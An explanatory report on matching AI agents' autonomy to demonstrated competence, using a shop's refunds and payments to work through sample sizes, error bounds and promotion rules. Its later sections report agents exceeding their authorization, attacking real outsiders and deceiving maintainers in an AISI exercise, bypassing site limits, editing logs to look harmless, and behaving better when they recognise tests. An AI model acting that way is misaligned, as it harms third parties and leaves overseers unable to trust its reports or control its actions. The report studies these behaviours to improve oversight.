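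Rollback makes some gates unnecessary. If the shop can restore yesterday's product descriptions in a minute, the agent can edit them freely and the shop can review the changes at the end of the day. Among developers who explained what would make them grant more autonomy, 19% asked for ways to limit or undo mistakes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep working over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

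An agent doing a job with several steps can prepare a remedy for each step in advance. *POLAR* describes SagaLLM, a system that prepares these remedies when it plans the work and runs them in reverse order if something fails. The method works best when the irreversible step comes last. The shop's agent could draft the email to the supplier, update the records and prepare the payment, all of which are easy to undo, and then stop at the confirmation gate just before sending the money. After a failure, it must also check what has already happened, because an agent that restarts may repeat a payment, as *Always-On Agents* warns.

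Undoing a mistake also requires somebody or something to notice it in time. Wu, Chen and colleagues tested YoloFS, a file layer that lets an agent review and reverse its own changes, on their 102 dangerous tasks. The agent reversed something in 66 of them, and the harm remained in 33 of the other 36. On a second set of tasks, which included leaked passwords, YoloFS left slightly more harm than having no approval, since restoring a file doesn't recall a leaked password. *Task-State Governance* recommends that the undo screen mark the effects it can't reverse, so that people don't rely on undo for them.

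The shop can replace the borrowed catch rate with its own by adding wrong invoices to the payment queue with the transfer switched off. If the clerk catches 12 out of 20, the catch rate is around 60%, and each check on a £5,000 payment saves about £30. With only 20 invoices, the true rate could be 40% or 80%, but the check would be worth 50 pence either way. If the clerk catches none, the shop should redesign the gate or lower the limit on what the agent can pay.

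## How competence can be demonstrated, and how much evidence it takes

The shop can now measure how many wrong invoices its clerk catches, but it has only assumed that the agent gets 1% of its actions wrong. Nearly every decision about refunds and payments so far depends on that figure. To measure it, the shop needs cases for the agent to work on, somebody who can tell whether the agent got each one right, and enough cases that a good result is unlikely to be luck.

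### Where the evidence can come from

| Evidence | How the shop gets it | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Looks up the model's published score | What the model can do on standard tasks | The shop's own rules, tools and customers |
| Simulation | Runs the agent on invented emails and a copy of the refund system | How it handles thousands of cases, including dangerous ones | Anything the simulation's builder didn't think of |
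| Shadow running | Has the agent propose refunds while a clerk decides and pays | How often the two agree on real cases | Mistakes they share, and the effects of the agent's own actions |
| Supervised work | Lets the agent act while a clerk checks | How it does on real cases with real effects | Errors the clerk overlooks |
| Incident records | Collects reports of harm, including other users' reports | Which serious failures can happen | How often they happen |

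Benchmarks are the easiest evidence to get because somebody else has done the work. τ-bench, a simulated customer service desk where agents issue refunds and change bookings, is probably the closest to the shop's needs. Researchers found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, however, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Agents most often broke the desk's rules by making wrong charges and refunds, whichever model they ran on. The shop can therefore watch for these mistakes, but it still doesn't know how often its own agent will get a refund wrong.

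Simulation can supply far more cases than real work. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to show that a system has no more than one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour mission. If the system receives ten inputs a second and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing would take over a million years. If it receives one input a month, testing would take 16 days, because each mission contains so few chances to fail. An office agent is much closer to one input a month than to ten a second, so the shop could simulate years of invoices in a few days.

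Somebody still has to judge the answers, and Butler and Finelli warn that this often makes a test much slower than the real operation. A program that generates the invoices can also record which ones are false, which makes the judging easy. But the invoices will vary only in the ways the program can vary them.

In shadow running, the clerk should decide before seeing the agent's proposal, since otherwise the two may agree only because the clerk went along with it. Someone should also review the disagreements, because the agent will sometimes be right. The method works best for single decisions, because in a task with several steps, once the clerk departs from the agent's first step, the rest of the agent's plan is for a situation that didn't occur.

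### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent gets a share *p* of refunds wrong and each refund is independent of the others. The chance that it gets *n* in a row right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a long clean run is unlikely. The usual 95% upper limit is the error rate at which a clean run would happen only one time in 20:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the limit is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A single error raises the limit to roughly 4.7/*n*.

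| Cases | Upper limit with no errors | Upper limit with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 100 | 3% | 4.7% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.95% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.016% |

An agent that handles 20 cases without a failure may well have a failure rate much lower than 14%, but the trial is too small to show it. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives figures for safety software. Showing a rate of fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 demands without a failure for 95% confidence, and about 46,000 for 99%.

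The shop pays perhaps 20 suppliers a month. After one month without errors, the agent's error rate could still be 14%, which would lose the shop £700 a payment on average. With a perfect checker, checking payments stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls to 0.01%, and the shop would need 125 years of error-free payments to show that the agent's rate is that low. If the checker caught only 13.6% of errors, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers caught, the break-even rate would be about 0.07%, which would take 17 years to show. Supervised work alone therefore can't justify dropping the check on payments in any practical timeframe.

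Competence is easier to demonstrate with refunds. Checking them costs more than it saves if the agent's error rate is below 1.25%, and 239 refunds without an error, about five weeks' work, would show that it is. But an agent with a 1% error rate has only a 9% chance of processing 239 refunds without an error, so the shop would usually reject an agent that is good enough.

It would be fairer to use a larger sample and allow some errors. Wiesbrock gives a standard formula for the size. If *p*₀ is the highest acceptable error rate and *p* is the rate the shop expects, the number of cases is at least

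*n* = (*a*√(*p*(1 − *p*)) + *b*√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)))² / (*p*₀ − *p*)²

Here *a* depends on how often the shop is willing to reject a good agent, and *b* on how often it is willing to accept a bad one. With a 20% chance of rejecting a good agent (*a* = 0.84) and a 5% chance of accepting a bad one (*b* = 1.645), an agent that gets 0.625% of refunds wrong would need about 1,600 refunds to show it is good enough, which would take about seven months. An agent that gets 1% wrong would need about 11,400, which would take more than four years.

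An agent whose error rate is close to the limit needs the most evidence, but misjudging it also costs the least. If the shop stops checking and the true error rate is 2%, it loses an average of 80 pence per refund to errors but saves the 50-pence check. The net loss is about £15 a week, which the owner might reasonably risk on weaker evidence. A similar gamble on payments could cost thousands of pounds, so there is no good reason to demand 95% confidence for both.

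The shop also can't restart the count after each error and wait for a clean run. An agent that gets 5% of refunds wrong has a 36% chance of getting all 20 refunds in a batch right, so it would probably pass within two or three batches.

### Failures too rare to test for

The payment problem is much larger for cars and aircraft. American drivers have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three a driverless car would need to drive about 300 million miles without one to show that it is no worse. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock estimate that demonstrating safety in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. Existing test fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far, so they conclude that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence.

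Even 10,000 copies of a system running side by side would need about 114 years to produce a single expected failure at Butler and Finelli's one-in-a-billion target. Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve this problem. In one experiment they cite, removing six bugs reduced a program's chance of failing on each input from 98% to under 0.1%, but each remaining bug was rarer and took longer to find. They estimated that the last bug that had to be removed would take 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood similarly concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is fairly modest.

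These calculations assume that nobody knew anything about the system beforehand. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system safety mailing list, calls this unrealistic because nobody would develop a car without taking many precautions first. It is better to ask how much the safe miles add to the confidence people already had.

Suppose the shop thinks the agent gets either 0.01% or 1% of payments wrong, and considers the two equally likely. After 100 clean payments, the chance that the agent has the 1% error rate falls from 50% to 27%. If the shop had good reason to put that chance at 10% to begin with, perhaps because the agent had done well in a realistic simulation, the same 100 payments would lower it to 4%.

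This approach makes a short trial more useful, but the answer depends heavily on the starting guess. The post accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove. Engineers can sometimes justify the starting guess by examining a program's design, which Ladkin and Littlewood say is usually necessary anyway. That is harder with a neural network, because nobody knows what most of its individual parameters mean.

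Rare errors matter most when they are also severe. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes agents' failures as mostly harmless, with a few catastrophes. If the agent misread an amount once in 10,000 refunds and sent £50,000, the error would cost the shop an average of £5 a refund, over twelve times as much as all the ordinary errors. Yet a trial of 500 refunds would have a 95% chance of not including a single such error.

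The daily £600 cap is a better answer to this than more testing. It keeps the average cost of the same fault to at most 6 pence a refund, whether or not anybody knows the fault exists. Incident records can help the shop decide which caps it needs, because they collect rare failures from many users. A single report of an agent sending £50,000 shows that it can happen.

### Errors over a long job

An agent with a low error rate per step can still fail often over a whole job. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and one error spoils the result, its chance of completing a 50-step job correctly is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. To complete 99% of such jobs, it could make only about one error in every 5,000 steps. Demonstrating that 99% completion rate with 95% confidence would take about 300 jobs, or 15,000 steps, without an error.

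Real agents don't follow this formula exactly. An agent that notices and repairs half its errors would finish about 78% of the jobs. But an early misunderstanding can make many later steps wrong, so errors often come in clusters. The shop should therefore run its trials on whole jobs and count how many succeed, instead of measuring the success rate of single steps and multiplying.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* adds that testers should check every step of a job as well as its result. An agent might email an invoice to the wrong supplier before paying the right one. A test of the final balance alone would count this as a success.

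### Why the average success rate misleads

OpenAI has published figures on its own researchers' use of coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between August and mid-October the agents succeeded without human help in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. At those rates, the same agents would average about 74% on a mix of nine monitoring tasks for every model-serving task, and about 30% if the proportions were reversed.

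The average can also rise because people get better at choosing what to delegate. At OpenAI, the agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. But OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they assigned, so the figures don't isolate the improvement in the agents. This limitation matters less to someone deciding what to delegate next month than to someone comparing models.

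The definition of success also matters. OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration* (2026), explains that an AI classifier judged the outcomes and that the figures exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes. If agents fail more often on tasks that are hard to judge, the published success rate is too high. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, but The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that "leading" means completing most of a task under human supervision. The two companies' percentages therefore can't be compared.

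Even an accurate success rate for one kind of task isn't enough to decide how much autonomy to give an agent, because it also matters whether people would notice a failure. Running serving code exposes its more obvious faults, so a researcher can let an agent try and throw away the failures. An agent that monitors a training run may fail by not reporting a problem, and nobody will know to look for it. Writing serving code could therefore be the safer task to delegate, even at a 25% success rate.

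Rabanser and colleagues break reliability down into four parts, which they measured by running each task five times, rewording the instructions and making tools fail on purpose. One part, *consistency*, is whether the agent gets the same result each time. They score each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, so a task the agent always or never completes scores 1 and a task it completes half the time scores 0. Two agents that both average 80% can therefore score differently. An agent that always succeeds at four tasks in five and always fails at the fifth scores 1, while an agent with an 80% chance at every task scores 0.36. The shop could avoid giving the first agent the tasks it always fails, but it would have to check everything the second one did. Consistency was low in all 15 models they tested, and smaller models often did as well as larger ones or better.

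*Robustness* is whether the agent copes with changed conditions. The models mostly handled broken tools well, but some did worse when the same request was worded differently, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Customers word the same request in many ways, so the shop should test with real emails rather than tidy ones written by the owner.

*Predictability* is how well the agent's confidence predicts its success. An agent that says it is 80% sure of every refund and gets 80% right is perfectly calibrated, but the clerk can't use its confidence to decide which refunds to check. That would require the agent to be less confident about the ones it gets wrong. Recent models have become better calibrated. Their ability to tell their failures from their successes has improved on customer service tasks but not on a benchmark of more open-ended work. A rule that sends only low-confidence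 cases to a person may therefore suit refunds better than research.

They define *safety* narrowly, as how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm follows. They leave it out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still get a good average.

The results come from two benchmarks, and a language model judged the safety violations, so the exact scores may not carry over to other work. The distinctions are still useful, and the shop can check consistency by giving the agent last month's emails five times.

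Averages also hide differences between groups of customers. Wiesbrock imagines a train that may fail to detect a person on the track at most once in 100 million times. If it failed to detect light-skinned people once in 10 billion times and dark-skinned people once in 50 million, it would roughly meet the target on average but fall short for dark-skinned people. Setting the target for each group separately solves this but takes more cases. If one customer in ten writes in French, the shop would need about 48 weeks to collect 239 refunds in French, compared with about five weeks for English and French combined.

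### What breaks the inference

Ladkin and Littlewood report that many developers want to use the formula to calculate reliability from their operating hours. This usually doesn't work, because the formula requires that cases are independent, every failure is detected, and future cases come from exactly the same mix as past ones. Office work doesn't fully meet any of these conditions.

They insist on "exactly" because of cases such as software with a hidden maintenance mode. Its operating history doesn't show the mode, since ordinary users never enter it. If a new customer's inputs differ only by including the one combination that switches the mode on, that customer will see the software fail repeatedly. In another example, a developer assured assessors that some software didn't depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

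For the shop, the equivalent might be an email claiming that a supplier has changed banks. Software that monitors the agent's domain can keep some unfamiliar cases away from the agent. If the trial included every kind of case but in the wrong proportions, the shop can correct the result by weighting each kind by how often it really occurs, as Wiesbrock suggests. Weighting can't correct for a kind of case that never appeared in the trial.

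Cases can also be less independent than they look. Running 26 τ-bench tasks five times each gives 130 results but covers only 26 situations. If an agent got all 130 right, the upper limit on its error rate for new tasks of the same kind would be about 11%, not the 2.3% that 130 independent cases would give. Likewise, 100 refunds for the same faulty kettle provide little more evidence than one.

The shop should count the clerk's corrections as the agent's failures, but even then the record contains only the errors that somebody noticed. If a clerk finds no errors in 500 refunds, the upper limit on the agent's error rate is about 0.6%, assuming the clerk catches every error. The limit rises to about 1% if the clerk catches 60% of planted errors, and to about 4.4% if the clerk catches 13.6%. The shop can reduce this problem by having a second person slowly check a random sample of refunds.

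Supervision makes an agent look more reliable than it would be alone, especially on long jobs. Each time a clerk corrects a step, the agent continues from a correct position it wouldn't have reached by itself. An agent that gets 99% of steps right would finish every 50-step job if a clerk corrected every error, but only 61% of them without a clerk. In OpenAI's September figures, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so those successes are evidence of what the agent can do with help.

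All of this assumes that the agent behaves the same in a trial as it does in real use, which may not be true of models that can tell when they are being tested.

### When to test again

Strictly speaking, if the shop rewrites the agent's instructions after a bad refund, the count goes back to zero, since the change may have fixed one error and introduced another. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes certificates that a developer would likewise have to renew after any such change. For example, a new tool that can alter a database creates new situations where the agent should ask for approval. The review can be faster when the change is small.

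Collecting all the evidence again after every update would be impractical for an agent whose supplier updates the model every few months. A reasonable compromise is to keep about 300 old refunds with known answers and run them through a copy of the refund system after every change. If the agent gets them all right, its error rate on similar cases is probably below 1%. The shop should keep some of the test cases away from whoever adjusts the agent's instructions, or the agent may end up fitted to the test.

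Rerunning the saved cases is enough for a small change, such as a new greeting at the top of each email. If the agent gets a new model, a new tool or a new source of text to read, it should also return to supervised work, because the saved cases can't contain problems that the change created. Its earlier record justifies some confidence at the start of the new trial, but how much is a matter of judgement.

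Some changes come from outside. A shop that starts selling furniture will get different complaints, and a supplier may update a model without telling anyone. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time to check whether an agent has become less reliable as its environment has changed. Running the 300 cases once a month would also reveal an unannounced update, if it affected refunds.

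### Finding the least help an agent needs

Most tests ask how often an agent succeeds alone, though the shop may be more interested in how much help it needs. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes an assisted evaluation for this purpose. The tester chooses a success rate and puts a person, or another AI, on standby:

1. The agent does the tasks with no help. If it reaches the chosen rate, it qualifies for the observer level, where the user only watches.
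2. If it falls short, it tries again with a helper who approves or rejects its actions.
3. If it still falls short, the helper also answers questions and gives advice. The help increases each round until the agent reaches the rate.
4. The helper logs everything, and the tester works out the autonomy level from the help the agent needed in the round it passed.

Measuring how much help an agent needs could reveal differences that a success rate can't. For example, two of a shop's agents might both complete 70% of refunds alone, but one might reach 99% with a few approvals while the other needs a clerk to explain the returns policy every time.

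Testing an agent that needs constant direction takes five rounds. Showing a 99% success rate with 95% confidence takes about 300 cases without a failure in each round, so the evaluation could take 1,500 cases. At 50 pence to judge each case, that costs £750, plus the helpers' pay. The tester can save money by starting with the level of help the agent seems most likely to need, then trying less help if it passes and more if it fails. Two rounds may then be enough. An AI helper would reduce the cost further, but it might catch different mistakes than a clerk would.

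A helper who saw the tasks in the first round already knows where the agent went wrong, so later rounds need new cases or new helpers. Each extra round also gives the agent another chance to pass by luck.

The shop would have to evaluate refunds and payments separately and demand a much higher success rate for payments. It should also use its own clerk as the helper, during ordinary work, because a helper with nothing else to do will probably catch more mistakes and make the agent seem to need less help than it does.

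## What a record of success does not show

After these trials, the shop may know that its agent gets 99% of refunds right. It won't know whether the agent searched the owner's private mailbox in the process, because a count of correct refunds doesn't record how the agent handled them.

### Competence, scope and aims

Before leaving an agent alone with a job, the shop would want it to do the job well, stay within what the owner asked for, and have no aim that conflicts with the owner's. The agent can fail any one of these requirements while meeting the other two.

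| Property | How it could fail at the shop | What the refund record would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The agent refunds £60 instead of £40 | An error, if somebody checks |
| Keeping to scope | The agent can't find an order number, so it searches the owner's private mailbox | A correct refund |
| No conflicting aim | The agent favours one supplier and hides that supplier's overcharging | Correct refunds |

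The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting its limits. This definition covers both overreach and conflicting aims, which may need different remedies. Clearer instructions could stop an agent that misjudged what the owner wanted, but they are unlikely to stop one that is pursuing a different aim.

Competence prevents accidents, but it can make the other failures more harmful. Suppose the shop's list of approved accounts has a loophole, and an agent tries to exploit it once in every 1,000 payments. Each successful attempt costs £5,000, as does each mistaken payment. A clumsy agent gets 1% of payments wrong and succeeds in one attempt in ten, so on average its mistakes cost £50 a payment and its overreach costs 50 pence. A skilled agent gets only 0.1% of payments wrong but succeeds in nine attempts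 in ten, so its mistakes cost £5 a payment and its overreach £4.50. The skilled agent loses much less overall, but overreach causes nearly half of that loss, compared with 1% for the clumsy agent, and making it more accurate won't reduce the loss from overreach.

A conflicting aim is even harder to detect from a record, because the agent could behave well until it had something to gain by misbehaving. If a disloyal agent would handle small refunds exactly as a loyal one does, 10,000 correct refunds don't change the odds that the agent is loyal. This is an extreme case, but no record of routine work can rule it out.

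### How often agents overreach

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthorizationBench, a benchmark that scores overreach separately from success. Its 286 tasks grew out of 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions and cover ten areas, including finance, travel and office work. Each task has an instruction, a definition of success and a list of actions that count as overreach. In one, a user asks an agent to work out why some code won't compile and to consult a forum. An agent that posts the user's private code on the forum has overreached, even if it then reports the right fix.

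The agent can always finish the task without overreaching, but its permissions don't prevent it from doing so. A simulated user answers the agent's questions and refuses to approve any action on the list.

Zhang and colleagues ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 24 combinations and 6,864 runs. Agents overreached in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort and in the same harness. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate also varied by harness, from about 14% in two of them to 18.9% in the other, so a good result for a model may not hold for every product built on it.

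Completing a task did not indicate that an agent had kept to its scope. Agents overreached in 19.1% of the runs they completed and 19.7% of those they didn't. Completion and overreach were also uncorrelated across the 24 combinations, but this is limited evidence because 19 of them completed between 93% and 97% of the tasks, which leaves little variation in completion. Overreach still varied across its full range among those 19, so the shop couldn't use completion rates to choose between them.

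More reasoning made almost no difference overall, with overreach in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. But the effect varied by model. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%.

More than a third of the overreach happened in tasks where it caused no direct harm to safety or privacy, so a test for such harm alone would miss it. Testing an agent only against attacks would also miss the more common problem. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overreached in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures, such as a vague request or a tedious official procedure, and in 17.6% when someone had planted a malicious instruction.

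Agents that consulted the user before finishing overreached in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The link held after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and area of work, but it is still only a correlation. Some tasks may make the limits easier to notice, which would make agents more likely both to ask and to stay within them. Agents also often asked too late. In 68.4% of the 313 overreaching runs in which the agent asked the user anything, it did so only after the first overreach.

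Real users might stop less overreach than the simulated user, which refused every overreach an agent proposed. In Yan's simulation of a personal assistant, people in one group approved 46% of the overreach they saw. Zhang and colleagues want studies with real users before anyone concludes that asking causes agents to overreach less.

The paper also says that someone who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to go beyond what they authorized in one of them. That seems too strong, because every task in the benchmark contains some pressure to overreach, and many office tasks probably contain none. But the runs lasted at most five minutes and the scoring covered only the listed actions, so the benchmark would miss overreach that develops over a long job or takes an unexpected form.

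Zhang and colleagues ran each of 30 tasks three times with each combination. If overreach occurred at random in 19% of runs, about 47% of these sets of three would include at least one case, but only 24.3% did. An agent that overreaches on a task therefore tends to do it again, which should make it easier for the shop to find the situations its agent handles badly.

### Two incident reports

In July 2026, AISI was testing AI agents on a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took action against real people and organizations that had nothing to do with the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real software project and deceived people to win approval for it. A maintainer refused the code,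 and AISI found no resulting harm.

The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the exercise look impossible to solve legitimately. But agents also overreached in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs.

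AISI concluded that the agents did all this to complete the exercise. If so, an agent with no hidden aim can still be dangerous if it pursues its assigned task too far. This risk may be greater with capable agents because they find more ways around an obstacle.

A follow-up by AISI staff, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), supports this. It put eight models through simulated exercises based on 100 scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7% and GPT-5.5 in none. But the main reason GPT-5.5 gave for holding back, in its written reasoning, was that the attack looked impractical. Its clean record may therefore be due more to a lack of skill than to respect for the limits, and a more skilled successor might not hold back.

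Järviniemi and colleagues also replayed the July incident in simulation, adding evidence that the target was a real person who had no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 kept attacking, although when asked separately it usually answered that an attack would cause real harm. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs when the researchers added an explicit ban to its notes on its earlier work. An owner therefore learns little about what an agent will do halfway through a difficult job by quizzing it on the shop's rules, even if it answers perfectly.

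Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases, some of them on US government websites. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact in the cases it had identified. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

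These cases are closer to office work than the July test. After some earlier and more serious incidents, Anthropic had judged such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That may be right about attacks, but the October cases suggest that a capable agent will sometimes go around everyday obstacles such as forms, fees and access limits instead of stopping. The shop therefore needs permissions that actually block a capable agent from its payroll, even if an awkward login page might be enough to keep out a clumsy one.

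Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the summer's incidents at AISI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were different failures, but that in all of them nobody was monitoring the agents. So even if the shop's agent is well tested, it needs a person or software watching what it does.

### Behaviour that changes under test

Anyone who certifies an agent assumes that its behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in real work. That assumption becomes doubtful once the agent can recognise a test.

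Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5 in the simulated exercises. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver an attack in 0.3% of runs, and Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer models were much more likely to recognise the exercises as alignment tests. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on this point.

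A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual and so look safer than it is. It may also look more dangerous than it is, if it thinks the people in an exercise are fake and treats them worse than it would treat real people. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate is hard to interpret.

It is also hard to measure how often models suspect a test. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it said it was an alignment test 45% of the time, although the question may have suggested the idea. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic found an earlier model privately considered that it might be in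 a test in about 29% of transcripts. The share was highest in the scenarios most relevant to losing control of an AI, such as those about resisting shutdown.

Models can also be wrong about being in a test. In July, Mythos 5 described the real people it was targeting as part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it often gave invalid reasons for this belief, and that these reasons always favoured carrying on. They therefore advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model says nothing around it is real.

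Test awareness can make a large trial much weaker evidence than it seems. Three hundred tests without overreach would normally put the upper limit on an agent's overreach rate at about 1%. If the agent recognised 270 of them as tests and behaved only because of that, the other 30 would put the limit at about 9.5%. If it recognised all of them, the trial would be no evidence of how it behaves in real work, and running more of the same tests wouldn't help.

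The problem is probably smaller for ordinary mistakes. An agent that misreads an invoice doesn't detect the mistake, so it can't choose to avoid it only when somebody is watching, though it might take more care then. The shop's measured error rate is therefore likely to be more reliable than its measured overreach rate.

The best remedy is to collect evidence from real work. The shop could pick 50 of last month's refunds at random and read the full log of each. The agent could not have known which ones the shop would pick. The Institute for Security and Technology likewise wants developers to rely less on tests before release and more on live monitoring and repeated authorization. But some temptations are rare, and a random sample will contain few of them. The shop would have to plant those cases, and an agent might recognise a planted case.

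### Whether competence is the wrong basis

These findings suggest an objection to matching autonomy to competence. Completion rates don't predict overreach, and some newer, more capable models overreach more than older ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Granting autonomy for competence could therefore give the most freedom to the agents best able to misuse it. On this view, the shop should base autonomy on whether an agent respects limits and treat its skill as secondary.

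Competence isn't enough, as the objection says, but it is still necessary. An agent that never overreaches but gets 10% of supplier payments wrong would still cost the shop an average of £500 a payment. Judging agents by overreach alone can also favour agents that often fail at their tasks. In one harness, Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort overreached in 16.8% of AuthorizationBench runs, better than average, but completed only 60.8% of the tasks.

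Competence is therefore necessary for autonomy but not sufficient. An agent should have to pass on each property separately, because a combined score would let skill at handling refunds make up for snooping. The evidence that newer models overreach more is mixed, since Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 did better, whatever the reason. Greater capability doesn't necessarily make agents worse at staying within their scope, but nobody should assume that it makes them better.

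The tests for the other properties are less developed. The best of them test whether an agent keeps to its scope. AuthorizationBench covers many everyday situations, and the shop can copy its method by writing tasks that have both an honest route and a tempting shortcut. For example, a refund above the agent's limit might need the owner's code, and the test could leave that code in a file the agent can read. The agent passes if it asks the owner and fails if it uses the code from the file. The shop should run the test on a copy of its systems with nothing blocking the shortcut, since otherwise the test would measure the permissions instead of the agent.

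Tests for conflicting aims exist mainly for AI research, where the worry is that a model might sabotage the work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed sabotage by four models. In another evaluation, AISI tested whether models would continue an attempt at sabotage. Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3%, and Opus 4.7 never. AISI advises caution because the tests cover few kinds of misbehaviour and models increasingly recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic has also published case studies of models acting on their own motives against a user's instructions, for instance to protect another model, and hopes developers will use them to measure similar failures. The shop could not learn from any of this whether its agent favours a supplier. It has to rely on outside evaluators to judge whether the model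 tends to have conflicting aims, and on the limits it sets on the agent's permissions to reduce the loss if the evaluators are wrong.

The shop also needs to test the agent's honesty, because the owner relies on the agent's reports to notice everything else. In July, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless after somebody challenged it. The shop can check for this fairly easily, since the refund system and the mailbox keep their own logs, but the agent must not be able to edit them. The shop can ask the agent each evening what it did, including anything that went wrong or that nobody asked for, and compare the answer with the logs. An omission may be an innocent mistake, so the shop should look at whether the omissions tend to make the agent look better.

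## Rules for widening and withdrawing autonomy

Suppose the shop's agent has stayed within its scope and handled refunds well for three months, with a clerk approving each one. The owner could let it work alone, wait another month, or try it alone on half the refunds. Without a rule, the choice will probably depend on how busy the clerk is. A promotion rule defines what record earns an agent more autonomy in one kind of task and who has to agree, while a demotion rule defines what causes the agent to lose that autonomy.

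### A robot that learns from its supervisor

Basich and colleagues designed one of the most fully worked-out rules, a competence-aware system for robots and cars with four levels of autonomy. At the first level, a person carries out the action. At the second, the robot needs approval before it acts. At the third, the robot acts while a person watches and can override it. At the fourth, it acts with nobody involved.

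An autonomy profile lists which levels the robot may use for each action in each situation. A delivery robot might drive along an empty path alone but need approval at a road crossing. Basich and colleagues advise designers to start with tight limits where failure is expensive and looser ones where it is cheap. From there, the robot learns as it works:

1. It predicts how likely a person is to approve, refuse or override each action at each level.
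2. From the levels its profile allows, it chooses the plan with the lowest expected cost, including the cost of the person's help.
3. It records how the person responds and updates its predictions.
4. Now and then it tries a neighbouring level, more often if that level looks cheap. If the profile doesn't allow the level, the robot must get a person's permission first.

Basich and colleagues call the last step gated exploration. The robot considers only neighbouring levels of autonomy, so it can't jump from needing approval to working alone.

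A proof shows that the robot will eventually settle on the best level of autonomy for every situation, meaning the level with the lowest expected cost given how the person actually tends to respond. The proof assumes that the robot keeps meeting every situation and that the person answers the same question nearly the same way each time, in a pattern that doesn't change. It also assumes that the person is willing to allow the best level and every level on the way to it. It puts no limit on how long this takes or how much goes wrong in the meantime.

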